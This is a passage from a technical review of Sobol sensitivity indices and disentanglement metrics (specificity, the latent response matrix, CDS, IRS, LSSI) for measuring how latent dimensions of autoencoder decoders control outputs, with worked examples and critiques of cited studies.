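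Single-anchor tests are still common. *Conditioned Graph Reconstruction of Brain Functional Network Connectivity Reveals Interpretable Latent Axes*, a study of brain scans, sets one latent dimension to 1 and the others to 0 before decoding. For the decoder above, this would give outputs of 1, 0 and 0 for $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$. *Disentangled Latent Spaces for Reduced Order Models using Deterministic Autoencoders* describes a ranking method from earlier work on fluid flow. The method decodes each dimension with all the others at zero, keeps the one whose output has the most energy, and then looks for the best dimension to add to it. For the same decoder, it would pick $z_1$ first. Adding either $z_2$ or $z_3$ alone would then contribute nothing, so the second choice would be arbitrary, even though the two together produce most of the variation in the output.

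Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the latent dimensions at once and divides the variance of the output among the dimensions and their combinations. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' developed the standard method, and the shares are called Sobol indices.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose the latent dimensions are independent and the output has a finite variance. The output is then a sum of terms, one for each group of dimensions:

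$$f(z) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(z_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(z_i,z_j) + \dots + f_{1\dots d}(z_1,\dots,z_d)$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. To get the main effect of one dimension, hold it fixed, average over all the others and subtract the constant, so $f_i = \mathbb{E}[y\mid z_i] - f_0$. The term for a pair is the part of their joint effect that the main effects leave unexplained:

$$f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[y\mid z_i,z_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0$$

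Larger groups follow the same pattern.

Each term averages to zero over any one of its own dimensions, because the subtraction has removed everything that would survive the averaging. Now take the product of two different terms. At least one dimension appears in only one of them, and averaging over that dimension makes the product zero. This step needs independence, since otherwise averaging over one dimension would also shift the others. The terms are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

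$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{1\dots d}$$

The first-order index $S_i$ is the share due to dimension $i$ alone. The total index $T_i$ adds up the shares of every term that contains $z_i$:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[y\mid z_i])}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid z_{\sim i})]}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

Here $z_{\sim i}$ means all the dimensions except $i$. Fixing those dimensions fixes every term that doesn't contain $z_i$, so the average remaining variance comes from the terms that contain $z_i$.

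In the example, let the three dimensions be independent standard normals. The mean output is 0. The main effect of $z_1$ is $z_1$, which has variance 1. The main effect of $z_2$ is $2z_2\,\mathbb{E}[z_3]$, which is zero, and the main effect of $z_3$ is also zero. The pair term $2z_2z_3$ has variance 4, so the output has variance 5.

| | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $z_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep variance from an anchor at zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |
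| First-order index | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The total indices add up to 1.8 because both members' indices include the pair's share of 0.8. *Tensor Approximation of Advanced Metrics for Sensitivity Analysis* (2017) cites a result by Liu and Owen that this sum equals the function's "mean dimension", which is the average number of variables in a term, with each term weighted by its variance. A decoder with no interactions has a mean dimension of 1.

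The first-order index $S_i$ is also the largest share of the variance that any function of $z_i$ alone can explain in outputs pooled from many latent vectors. A polynomial in $z_2$ of any degree would explain none of the variance here, even though $z_2$ contributes to 80% of it.

### Estimating the indices

The definitions suggest a nested loop, which fixes one dimension, averages over the others, and repeats for many values. According to gsa-module's *Sobol’ Sensitivity Indices*, the documentation of a software package, the number of model runs per dimension grows with the square of the sample size. With samples of 1,000, that means at least a million decoder calls for each dimension. The usual algorithm reuses its outputs and needs far fewer:

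1. Draw two matrices $A$ and $B$, each with $N$ rows and $d$ columns. Every row is an independent latent vector.
2. For each dimension $i$, copy $A$ and replace its column $i$ with the same column of $B$. Call the result $A_B^{(i)}$.
3. Decode every row of $A$, $B$ and the $d$ mixed matrices.
4. Estimate the numerators of the two indices, then divide them by the variance of the outputs.

Sun, Roberts and colleagues, in *A comparison of global sensitivity techniques and sampling method*, write out the two estimators, usually credited to Saltelli and Jansen respectively:

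$$V_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(B)_j\big(f(A_B^{(i)})_j - f(A)_j\big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid z_{\sim i})] \approx \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j}\big(f(A)_j - f(A_B^{(i)})_j\big)^2$$

Row $j$ of the mixed matrix shares only $z_i$ with row $j$ of $B$, so any covariance between their outputs must come from the main effect of $z_i$. The mixed row shares every dimension except $z_i$ with row $j$ of $A$, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs is the variance that $z_i$ causes while the other dimensions stay fixed.

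For example, let one row of $A$ be $(0.5, 1, -1)$ and the matching row of $B$ be $(-1, 2, 0.5)$. Their outputs are −1.5 and 1. Replacing the second entry of the row from $A$ with the one from $B$ gives $(0.5, 2, -1)$, with an output of −3.5. For $z_2$, this row contributes −2 to the average in the Saltelli estimator and 2 to the average in the Jansen estimator. Over many rows, the averages approach 0 and 4, which correspond to indices of 0 and 0.8.

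The algorithm needs $N(d+2)$ decoder calls, the same count that *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives for models in general. With ten dimensions and $N = 1{,}000$, this is 12,000 calls, about as many as sweeping each of the ten dimensions over 51 values from 24 anchors. An experimenter who wants only the total indices can save 1,000 calls by not decoding $B$.

However, a sample of 1,000 rows may not be enough. In the example, the standard errors for $z_2$ are about 0.05 for the first-order index and 0.07 for the total index, even if the variance of the output is known. Sampling error can therefore produce a first-order estimate of −0.05, although the true index cannot be negative. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2021), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, say that practical problems often need between $10^4$ and $10^8$ samples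 for each index.

The Saltelli estimator also becomes much noisier when the mean output is far from zero. Adding 100 to every output in the example leaves the true indices unchanged but raises the standard error for $z_2$ from 0.05 to about 1.8, which makes the estimate useless. Subtracting the mean output first avoids the problem. The Jansen estimator uses only differences between outputs, so any added constant cancels.

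In *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, Miao and Matveev (2025) analysed a small network that predicts diabetes from eight measurements. The confidence intervals of their sensitivity estimates narrowed steadily as the sample size grew from 128 to 65,536. They then retrained the network on the four most influential measurements and reached about 80% accuracy on the test set, compared with 82.5% using all eight and 69% using the other four. They consider the method practically impossible for large image classifiers, which have a separate input for every pixel. This obstacle does not apply to a decoder with ten latent dimensions, because it has only ten inputs regardless of image size.

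Grouping pixels can also reduce the number of inputs for an image classifier. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) divide a picture into regions, fade each region by a random amount, and apply the Jansen estimator to the classifier's score. Xplique, a software library that includes their method, defaults to a grid of 8 by 8 regions and a design size of 32, which by the formula above requires 2,112 classifier calls per picture. In one picture of cats, the tufts on the ears mattered only in combination with an eye. Comparing the first-order and total indices revealed this interaction.

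### Images and other vector outputs

Sobol indices divide the variance of a single scalar output, and *Sobol' Matrices For Multi-Output Models With Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) notes that there is no generally accepted extension to several outputs. The simplest approach is to compute the indices separately for each output, which needs no extra decoder calls. *Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, 2026) does this for physical simulations by splitting the variance at each point in space or time.

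For an image decoder, the indices form a map for each latent dimension, showing its share of the variance at every pixel. The maps are unreliable where the picture barely changes. A background pixel that never varies has no index, since the formula divides zero by zero, and one that varies only through rounding errors might have a total index close to 1. Plotting the variance next to the share makes such pixels easy to recognise.

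To get one number per dimension, an experimenter can add up the numerators over all outputs and divide by the sum of the variances:

$$T_i^{\mathrm{all}} = \frac{\sum_p \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(y_p\mid z_{\sim i})]}{\sum_p \mathrm{Var}(y_p)}$$

This weights each output by its variance. Suppose the decoder in the example has a second output, $0.5z_2$, with a variance of 0.25. The total index of $z_2$ is 0.8 for the first output and 1 for the second. The combined index is $4.25/5.25$, or 0.81, while the plain average of the two indices is 0.9. As with CES, rescaling one output changes the combined index.

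Another option is to describe the output with fewer numbers before computing indices. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) describes either choosing a few scalar quantities or writing each output as a mixture of basic patterns and analysing their weights. For a face decoder, a scalar quantity might be the angle of the head.

The distance from a reference image is a poor choice, because it can create interactions that the decoder doesn't have. Suppose the output is $z_1 + z_2$, which has no interaction, and the experimenter analyses its squared distance from zero:

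$$(z_1+z_2)^2 = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + 2z_1z_2$$

Squaring the output $z_1+z_2$ gives the terms $z_1^2$, $z_2^2$ and $2z_1z_2$. With standard normal inputs, these have variances of 2, 2 and 4, so half the variance appears to come from an interaction. *Efficient estimation of divergence-based sensitivity indices with Gaussian process surrogates* (2019) points out that Sobol indices are invariant only under linear transformations. For example, a brightness of $e^{z_1+z_2}$ has an interaction that disappears when we take its logarithm. Anyone who claims that two dimensions interact should therefore state the scale of the output.

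### Sweep variance as a total index

The numerator of the total index is the variance of the output when $z_i$ alone is swept from an anchor, averaged over anchors. The FVH-LT matrix of Lang and colleagues has the same form, so each entry would be an unnormalised total index if the anchors followed the chosen latent distribution and the swept values followed the distribution of $z_i$. Dividing by the variance of the feature would then give $T_i$. In the example, with normally distributed swept values, the output variance over a sweep of $z_2$ is 0 from an anchor with $z_3 = 0$ and 16 from an anchor with $z_3 = 2$. The average over normally distributed anchors is 4.

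The formula for the 2025 version of CES doesn't define the change in $z_k$. If the experimenter replaces $z_k$ with a fresh random draw from its distribution, the score is exactly twice the unnormalised total index summed over all pixels, because it is the Jansen estimator without the factor of one half.

Lang and colleagues draw their anchors from the posteriors of real inputs, so the anchors follow the aggregate posterior. Their sweep values are evenly spaced, so they usually don't follow the dimension's distribution. A fine grid from −3 to 3 has a variance of 3, while a standard normal has a variance of 1. If every response is linear at every anchor, using the grid instead of the standard normal triples every entry but doesn't change the ranking.

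When responses are curved, the ranking of dimensions can change with the input distribution. For the output $4.5z_1 + z_2^3$ with normal inputs, $z_1$ contributes a variance of 20.25 and $z_2$ a variance of 15. On the even grid, the contributions are 60.75 and 104. The order reverses because the cube changes fastest at extreme values, which the grid includes far more often than the normal distribution does.

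Interactions get more weight if the anchors are also sampled evenly. If all three dimensions in the main example are uniform between −3 and 3, $z_1$ contributes a variance of 3 and the pair contributes 36, so the total index of $z_2$ rises from 0.8 to 0.92. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) addresses the general problem by calculating how fast the indices change as the assumed input distributions change. A simple fix for a latent sweep is to space the values evenly in probability instead of distance. With 51 values, these would be the midpoints of 51 equally likely intervals.

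### Squared derivatives and Morris screening

When the decoder is differentiable, its slopes give a quick upper limit on the total index. The derivative-based index is the mean squared slope over the latent distribution:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For independent standard normal dimensions, $T_i \le \nu_i/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance of a smooth function of a standard normal variable is at most its mean squared slope. Applying this at each anchor and averaging over anchors gives the bound. In the main example, the slope with respect to $z_2$ is $2z_3$, so $\nu_2 = 4$ and the bound is 0.8, which equals the total index $T_2$.

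The limit is exact only when the output is a straight line in $z_i$ at every anchor. For the output $\tanh(5z)$, the mean squared slope is about 2.6 but the variance is only 0.84, so the limit is about 3, which is uninformative because no share can exceed 1. Small values are more useful, since a dimension with $\nu_i$ close to zero can't have much effect on the output of a smooth decoder. This doesn't hold if the output has an exact jump, because automatic differentiation gives a slope of zero on both sides and $\nu_i$ leaves out the jump.

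Researchers have used such derivative-based indices with conditional VAEs, whose decoders receive known quantities as well as latent numbers. Molamohammadi, Rezaei-Shoshtari and Quitoriano, in *Jacobian of Conditional Generative Models for Sensitivity Analysis of Photovoltaic Device Processes*, computed them for the inputs of a solar-cell manufacturing process and compared them with indices from sampling. *Bayesian inference of petrophysical properties with generative spectral induced polarization models* (2022) describes the two sets as consistent and uses the derivative-based indices for a model of the electrical properties of rocks. Both studies scored known physical parameters, not latent dimensions. Agreement on a smooth process also doesn't guarantee agreement on a decoder whose output changes abruptly.

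*Decoder Decomposition for the Analysis of the Latent Space of Nonlinear Autoencoders* (2024) applies a related idea to latent dimensions. Its decoder reconstructs wind-tunnel measurements, which the study breaks down into basic flow patterns. The study then ranks and selects latent dimensions by the average rate at which each pattern's weight changes with each dimension.

Morris screening replaces the derivative with a finite difference. It shifts one dimension by $\Delta$ from many different anchors and divides each change in the output by $\Delta$ to get an elementary effect. It then reports the effects' mean absolute value, $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. In the main example with normal anchors, every elementary effect of $z_1$ is 1, so $\mu^*$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0. The elementary effects of $z_2$ are $2z_3$, with a $\mu^*$ of 1.6 and a $\sigma$ of 2. Absolute values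 are necessary because the plain mean of these effects is zero.

A large $\sigma$ means that a dimension's effect differs between anchors, which can result from interactions or from nonlinearity in that dimension alone. An output of $z^2$, for example, also has a $\sigma$ of 2 but involves no interaction. The method is attractive because it needs few decoder calls. If each step starts where the previous one ended, 50 passes through ten dimensions take 550 calls. An experimenter could use the results to exclude inactive dimensions, then compute Sobol indices for the rest.

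Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods and a Comparative Case Study*, compared several methods on a classifier of handwritten digits. They ranked the pixels with each method and tested how well the top-ranked pixels alone identified the digit. Morris screening with 50 samples and the total Sobol index with 300 did best, while the squared-derivative index was inconsistent even with 1,000. These results are only weak guidance for decoders, which have far fewer inputs and usually smoother ones.

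### Correlated latent dimensions

All these formulas assume that the latent dimensions are independent. They are independent in draws from a VAE's usual prior, but can be correlated in the aggregate posterior. *AutoSciLab* (2024) found correlations among the latent dimensions of a traditional autoencoder. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (2021) describes aggregate posteriors that are "rotated" relative to the true factors and so contain correlations the factors don't have.

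As an example of the problem, suppose the decoder outputs $z_1$ and does not use $z_2$, but the two dimensions are standard normals with a correlation of 0.9.

| Score | $z_1$ | $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Either index with independent draws | 1 | 0 |

The first-order index of $z_2$ is 0.81 because $z_2$ predicts $z_1$, just as a probe could predict the grey square's brightness from a dimension that the decoder did not use. The total index of $z_1$ is too low because $z_1$ varies little once $z_2$ is fixed, so the only dimension that controls the output seems to have a small effect. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli warn that ignoring correlations can greatly distort a sensitivity analysis, and point out that the rule $S_i \le T_i$ assumes independent inputs.

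The column-swapping algorithm doesn't solve this. If the rows of $A$ and $B$ are encoded inputs, replacing one column breaks the correlation, so the mixed rows follow a different distribution. For the output $z_1 + z_2$ with the same correlation, the definitions give each dimension a first-order index of 0.95 and a total index of 0.05. The algorithm returns 0.5 and 0.26. This pair matches neither those values nor the values for independent inputs, where both indices are 0.5. A first-order estimate well above the total estimate suggests that the inputs are correlated.

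For a test of control, the best remedy is usually to make the inputs independent. An experimenter can draw them from the prior, or shuffle each column of the encoded vectors separately, which preserves each dimension's distribution. Either method gives the correct answer in the last row of the table. But some of the new combinations may be off-support, so the density checks for sweeps apply here too.

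If the unfamiliar combinations produce nonsense, treating the correlated dimensions as one group and swapping their columns together is better, because this preserves the correlation inside the group. The group must still be independent of the other dimensions. *Sensitivity analysis using Sobol’ indices*, from the documentation of the statistics library OpenTURNS, defines a closed index for a group, which includes its members' main effects and their interactions with each other, and a total index, which adds interactions with outside dimensions. Groups also help identify which dimensions interact. In the main example, the closed and total indices for the group of $z_2$ and $z_3$ are both 0.8, so the two interact only with each other. The indices can't separate the effects of dimensions within a correlated group, but those dimensions rarely vary separately in the data.

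Shapley effects divide the variance differently. A dimension's Shapley effect is how much it adds to the share of variance explained when the latent dimensions are revealed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. When the dimensions are independent, this splits the variance from each interaction equally among the dimensions involved, which gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in the main example. The effects always add up to 1 and are never negative, even when the dimensions are correlated.

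These are attractive properties, but Shapley effects don't test control. In the table, $z_2$ gets 0.405 although the decoder ignores it, because revealing $z_2$ first would explain much of the variance. An exact calculation also needs the explained variance for every possible group, and ten dimensions have 1,024 groups, counting the empty one. (Shapley values for single predictions are a different tool. *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships* (2025) uses them to measure how much each latent dimension of a VAE contributes to predictions of material properties, which isn't a measure of its effect on decoded images.)

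Another method separates what an input contributes on its own from what it shares with correlated inputs. *Achieving Occam's razor* applies it to an encoder to find which parameters of a scientific model influence each latent dimension. In principle, the same calculation would work for a decoder.

### Interactions in trained models

Few studies report Sobol indices for the latent dimensions of a generative model. Desai, Addamane and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest example in *Self-driving lab discovers principles for steering spontaneous emission beyond conventional Fourier optics*. They trained a VAE with four latent dimensions to generate light patterns, each a curve of 3,840 values, and projected these patterns onto a semiconductor surface to steer the light it emits. A search algorithm explored the latent space for patterns that sent the most light in a chosen direction. The best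 patterns combined a curved, lens-like shape with a steady, grating-like slope.

Desai and colleagues then computed first-order and total indices for the curvature and slope of the decoded patterns. No single latent dimension had a strong effect on curvature, but combinations of dimensions did. $z_4$ by itself had a weak effect on slope, but it had a strong effect in combination with the other dimensions. The total indices therefore revealed control that rank correlations between single dimensions and the same properties had largely missed.

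Some of their other conclusions are less secure. They report that the latent dimensions are uncorrelated, but they calculated the correlations over 10,000 points from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly through a space. The coordinates of such points are almost uncorrelated regardless of what the VAE has learned. They also interpret the interactions as a sign that the search algorithm had found a correlated subspace of good patterns. If they sampled the latent space in the same way for the indices, the interactions are a property of the decoder and would exist even without the search. A gap between a dimension's first-order and total indices doesn't identify which other dimensions it interacts with. Four dimensions form only six pairs, so it would be practical to report an index for each pair.

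*Neural Decomposition* (Märtens and Yau, 2020) builds the variance decomposition into the decoder instead of estimating it afterwards. The model is a conditional VAE that receives a latent number $z$ and a known property $c$ of each example. Its decoder adds up the outputs of separate networks for the effect of $z$, the effect of $c$ and their interaction. Without constraints, the split is arbitrary, because the interaction network receives both inputs and can also learn the main effects. During training, Märtens and Yau therefore penalise any network whose output does not average to zero over each of its inputs.

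They tested this on artificial data with 25 features whose true decomposition they knew. A linear decoder and an unconstrained one gave wrong decompositions, while the constrained decoder recovered the right one. They then applied it to the activity of 7,500 genes in 820 mouse immune cells, which earlier researchers had exposed to one of two bacterial substances. The latent dimension followed the time since exposure. Three genes that an earlier linear analysis had singled out, including *Tnf*, again showed strong interactions, meaning that how their activity changed over time depended on the substance.

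As written, the constraint weights all values in each input's range equally, but the prior for $z$ is normal. For example, $(z^2 - \tfrac{4}{3})c$ averages to zero over $z$ between −2 and 2, so it counts as a pure interaction under the constraint. With a standard normal $z$, it averages to $-c/3$, which is a main effect of $c$. The variance shares therefore add up exactly only for uniformly distributed inputs.

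Märtens and Yau also trained the model on photographs of celebrities, with labels for gender, smiling, glasses and beards. The single latent dimension mainly controlled background brightness, and its interactions with the labels were relatively small. When they left all smiling men out of the training data, their model gave photographs of smiling men an average log-likelihood of −2,497, compared with −3,181 for an ordinary conditional VAE. Their model had learned the effect of smiling from the women and could add it to a man's face.

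## Measuring whether a dimension controls only one thing

A dimension can have a strong, perfectly linear effect and still be awkward to use. Suppose each unit increase in $z_1$ turns a generated face by 10 degrees and widens its smile by 4 millimetres. Both responses have an $R^2$ of 1, but a user can't turn the head using $z_1$ without also changing the smile.

To detect such mixing, an experimenter needs a list of properties, and the choice of list affects the answer. In Mammen and colleagues' driving model, shifting $z_5$ changed the car's starting speed and final speed equally. An engineer who lists the two speeds separately would call this mixing, but one who lists only "speed" would not. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about colour. A model may represent colour as hue and saturation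 or as red, green and blue. Both are valid, but a model that learned one will get a lower score if the metric assumes the other.

The main measures of selectivity differ in what the experimenter changes and what they then look at:

| Measure | What the experimenter changes | What they look at | Needs known factors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention specificity | One latent dimension | How concentrated the output change is | No |
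| Latent response matrix | One latent dimension | The re-encoded latent vector | No |
| Causal disentanglement score | One latent dimension, using values that go with one factor | That dimension's re-encoded value | Yes |
| Interventional robustness score | The factors behind the data | The encoder's posterior mean | Yes |
| Latent space separation index | Usually one latent dimension | Overlap between the features that different dimensions affect | No |

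### Intervention specificity

In their 2025 study, Roy and colleagues define the specificity of dimension $i$ as

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{H(p_i)+\varepsilon}$$

To compute the score, one changes the dimension, squares the resulting change in each pixel, and divides each square by their sum to get the shares $p_i$. $H$ is the Shannon entropy of these shares, which is low when a few pixels account for most of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Roy and colleagues suggest that a high score means "more semantically meaningful encoding".

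The formula contains nothing about meaning. If the change is spread evenly over $m$ pixels, the entropy is $\ln m$ and the specificity is about $1/\ln m$:

| Effect of the dimension | Entropy | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Brightens a whole 64 × 64 grey image | 8.32 | 0.12 |
| Brightens the same image at 128 × 128 | 9.70 | 0.10 |
| Changes the smile and the lipstick within 100 pixels | 4.61 | 0.22 |
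| Changes one pixel by a millionth | 0 | $1/\varepsilon$ |

The dimension that mixes two properties scores almost twice as high as the one that only changes brightness. The score also falls when the image has more pixels, even though the dimension's effect is the same.

For a standard VAE, the published specificity was 0.191 on dSprites, a dataset of small white shapes, and 0.123 on 3DShapes, a dataset of coloured 3D scenes. These values correspond to equal changes in about 190 of the 4,096 outputs for dSprites and about 3,400 of the 12,288 for 3DShapes. The dSprites shapes cover little of the picture, so almost any effect on them is concentrated in a few outputs. However, the DCI disentanglement score was much higher for the 3DShapes model (0.669) than for the dSprites model (0.100).

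The last row of the table matters in practice because dividing by the total removes the size of the effect. Roy and colleagues' VQ-VAE, whose codebook absorbed most of the interventions, had a specificity above 200,000 on dSprites, while the continuous models scored about 0.19. The VQ-VAE's score mostly reflects the choice of $\varepsilon$, so it is better to exclude dimensions whose effect is close to zero before using this measure.

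Specificity scores also can't safely be compared between studies. In 2026, Roy and colleagues reported average specificities between 0.038 and 0.053. With at most 4,096 outputs and a small $\varepsilon$, the formula above can't give less than 0.12, so they presumably used a different one. This affects how to interpret the correlation they report between specificity and performance on later tasks.

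### Decoding and re-encoding

Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, avoid pixel distances by using the model's own encoder to measure the change. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw a latent vector $z$ from the prior.
2. Replace $z_j$ with a new random value $\tilde z_j$ and leave the other coordinates alone.
3. Decode both vectors and pass both outputs through the encoder.
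4. Compare the two re-encoded vectors, coordinate by coordinate.

Writing $h$ for decoding followed by encoding, the response of dimension $k$ to a change in dimension $j$ is

$$M_{jk}^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,|h_k(z \text{ with } z_j \leftarrow \tilde z_j) - h_k(z)|^2\,\big]$$

The squared difference between two independent standard normal values averages 2, so the factor of one half makes $M_{jj}$ equal to 1 when the encoder recovers the new value exactly. For a linear decoder, $M_{jj}$ is $1-\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the dimension's posterior variance, so it is 0.99 when the variance is 0.01 and 0 when the dimension has collapsed and the variance is 1.

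The off-diagonal entries show which dimensions are related. For example, a model might use two dimensions to encode an angle as a point on a circle. Changing one coordinate moves the point off the circle, but the decoder still draws an ordinary angle. Re-encoding that output gives a point on the circle with both coordinates changed. $M_{12}$ and $M_{21}$ are then both well above zero, and Leeb and colleagues recommend treating the two dimensions as one variable.

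Leeb and colleagues also read the matrix as a causal graph in which one dimension can be the "parent" of another. This reading needs care because setting $z_j$ in the decoder doesn't change $z_k$. The response in $z_k$ arises only when the encoder processes the new output. If the encoder represents large squares as brighter than they are, a dimension that controls only size will produce a response in the brightness dimension. They show that such errors are small when reconstructions are accurate and the encoder is not too sensitive to small changes in its input.

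A matrix can also look clean when one dimension controls several factors. Suppose $z_1$ controls both head angle and smile, and no other dimension encodes either. Re-encoding recovers $z_1$ and changes no other dimension, so the row for $z_1$ shows no mixing. Detecting this kind of mixing requires known factors.

### The causal disentanglement score

The conditioned response matrix has a row for each known factor and a column for each latent dimension. To fill the entry for factor $c$ and dimension $j$, Leeb and colleagues take inputs that are identical except for $c$, such as one scene with every possible floor colour. They encode these inputs, replace $z_j$ with the resulting values, decode and re-encode, and measure how strongly $z_j$ responds. If $z_j$ encodes only size, inputs that differ only in floor colour have nearly the same $z_j$, so the replacements change almost nothing and the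 entry is close to zero.

This works only if the starting value of $z_j$ comes from the same set of inputs as the replacement. The printed formula instead draws the starting vector from the prior. The two values would then usually belong to objects of different sizes, so the size dimension would respond strongly for every factor.

The causal disentanglement score (CDS) summarises the matrix $M^*$:

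$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{\sum_j \max_c M^*_{cj}}{\sum_{c,j} M^*_{cj}}$$

A dimension can respond to one factor without penalty, but responding to any others lowers the score. Suppose there are three factors and two dimensions, with responses of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Each dimension's largest response is added up and divided by the sum of all responses, which gives 1.4 / 2 = 0.7. The lowest possible value with three factors is 1/3, so rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1 gives (0.7 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.55.

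In the main experiment, Leeb and colleagues trained β-VAEs on 3DShapes:

| Latent dimensions | β | CDS | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Both scores rose steadily with β, and CDS was always higher. Leeb and colleagues think DCI scores lower because it counts correlations that have no causal effect. In a model with 24 dimensions and β = 4, DCI linked both dimension 4 and dimension 20 to object size. Changing dimension 20 produced a response in dimension 4, but not vice versa, and the conditioned matrix attributed size mainly to dimension 20. DCI's link between dimension 4 and size therefore looks like the kind of false positive a probe can produce.

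The gap between the scores is weaker evidence, because part of it may come from arithmetic. The standard DCI score uses an entropy, while CDS uses the largest share. With two factors, a dimension whose responses split 90 to 10 gets 0.53 under the entropy rule and 0.8 under the other. (Leeb and colleagues describe the two calculations as identical, but the CDS formula contains no entropy.)

A more serious weakness of CDS is that it doesn't penalise a model for leaving factors out. On MPI3D, a dataset of a robot arm moving objects with seven factors, the model with β = 8 reached a perfect CDS of 1 on the simplified images, while its DCI was 0.13. On the same images, the model with β = 4 had collapsed to two active dimensions, and the β = 8 model, which was regularised more strongly, is unlikely to have kept more. A model with one active dimension that responds to one factor would also score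 1. Papers that report CDS should therefore always report the number of active dimensions and the reconstruction error too.

### Changing the data instead of the latent vector

*Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) tests the opposite direction, from the true factors to the latent dimension. Its interventional robustness score (IRS) measures how much a dimension's value shifts when factors it isn't supposed to encode change. The experimenter fixes one true factor, such as size, at a single value and computes the dimension's average posterior mean. They then change all the other factors, record the largest shift from that average, and repeat for every size. To get the score, they divide the average of these largest shifts by the largest shift possible when no factor is fixed, and subtract the result from 1. Each dimension gets its highest score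 across the factors.

For example, suppose the posterior mean is the object's size plus 0.2 times its horizontal position, with both factors between −1 and 1. With size fixed, position can shift the dimension by at most 0.2. With nothing fixed, the largest shift is 1.2, so the IRS is $1 - 0.2/1.2$, or 0.83. If four independent factors besides size each contribute 0.2 times their value, the largest shifts are 0.8 and 1.8, and the IRS falls to 0.56. Size still explains 86% of the dimension's variance if all five factors vary equally, so an average-based score would barely reflect the problem.

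Suter and colleagues found a case like this among the 50 dimensions of their five models. One dimension followed size almost linearly on average. It ranked in the top 18% by a DCI-type score and the top 33% by mutual information. But it ranked in the bottom 4% by IRS, because position and orientation could also shift its value considerably. The ranking of whole models also depended on the score used, with the β-TCVAE variant first of five by IRS and last by the DCI-type score.

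The method can use ordinary labelled data even when the factors are correlated, as long as they don't cause each other. If a 3D printer makes certain shapes mostly in red, comparing red objects with blue ones would mix the effect of colour with that of shape. The method therefore reweights the examples to estimate the effect of changing colour alone.

IRS is a causal measure, but it tests the encoder. The experimenter changes the scene and records the latent value without running the decoder, so a dimension that perfectly follows brightness would get an IRS of 1 even if the decoder gave it a weight of zero, like $z_2$ in the grey-square example. IRS can show that a latent value reliably measures one factor, but not that setting the value controls that factor.

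Roy and colleagues (2026) use two selectivity scores for tabular data. These also test the encoder, using the same shifts of related columns as their linearity score. Both use entropy to measure how far each dimension responds to a single group of columns. Modularity gives every dimension equal weight, while feature-group disentanglement weights dimensions by their total response. If one strong dimension responds to a single group and nine weak ones respond evenly to all groups, modularity is 0.1 and feature-group disentanglement is close to 1. Roy and colleagues compare feature-group disentanglement to the completeness part of DCI, but it corresponds to the disentanglement part because it computes entropy over groups for each dimension. They also recompute both scores with ten random assignments of columns to groups, which is a useful control for any score that depends on groups chosen by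 people.

### The latent space separation index

Most real datasets have no list of true factors. For these, Lang and colleagues propose the latent space separation index (LSSI), which they can calculate from the FVH-LT matrix of output variances. If $A_k$ is the row for dimension $k$, the index is

$$\mathrm{LSSI} = c_1 c_2\,\frac{\sum_{k<j}\lVert A_k - A_j\rVert_1}{\sum_{k<j}\big(\lVert A_k\rVert_1 + \lVert A_j\rVert_1\big)}$$

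For a single pair of dimensions, the fraction is 0 if their rows are identical and 1 if they affect completely different features. The two corrections lower the score of models that separate only a few features or rely on one dimension. Both use a threshold $\tau$, the $p$-th largest entry in a matrix with $p$ features. The coverage correction $c_1$ is the share of features with at least one entry that reaches $\tau$. The utilisation correction $c_2$ uses $\pi_k$, row $k$'s share of the sum of all entries that reach $\tau$. These shares give an effective number of dimensions, $K_{\mathrm{eff}} = 1/\sum_k \pi_k^2$, and $c_2$ is $(K_{\mathrm{eff}}-1)/(K_{\max}-1)$, capped at 1, where $K_{\max}$ is the largest number of informative dimensions found in any training run.

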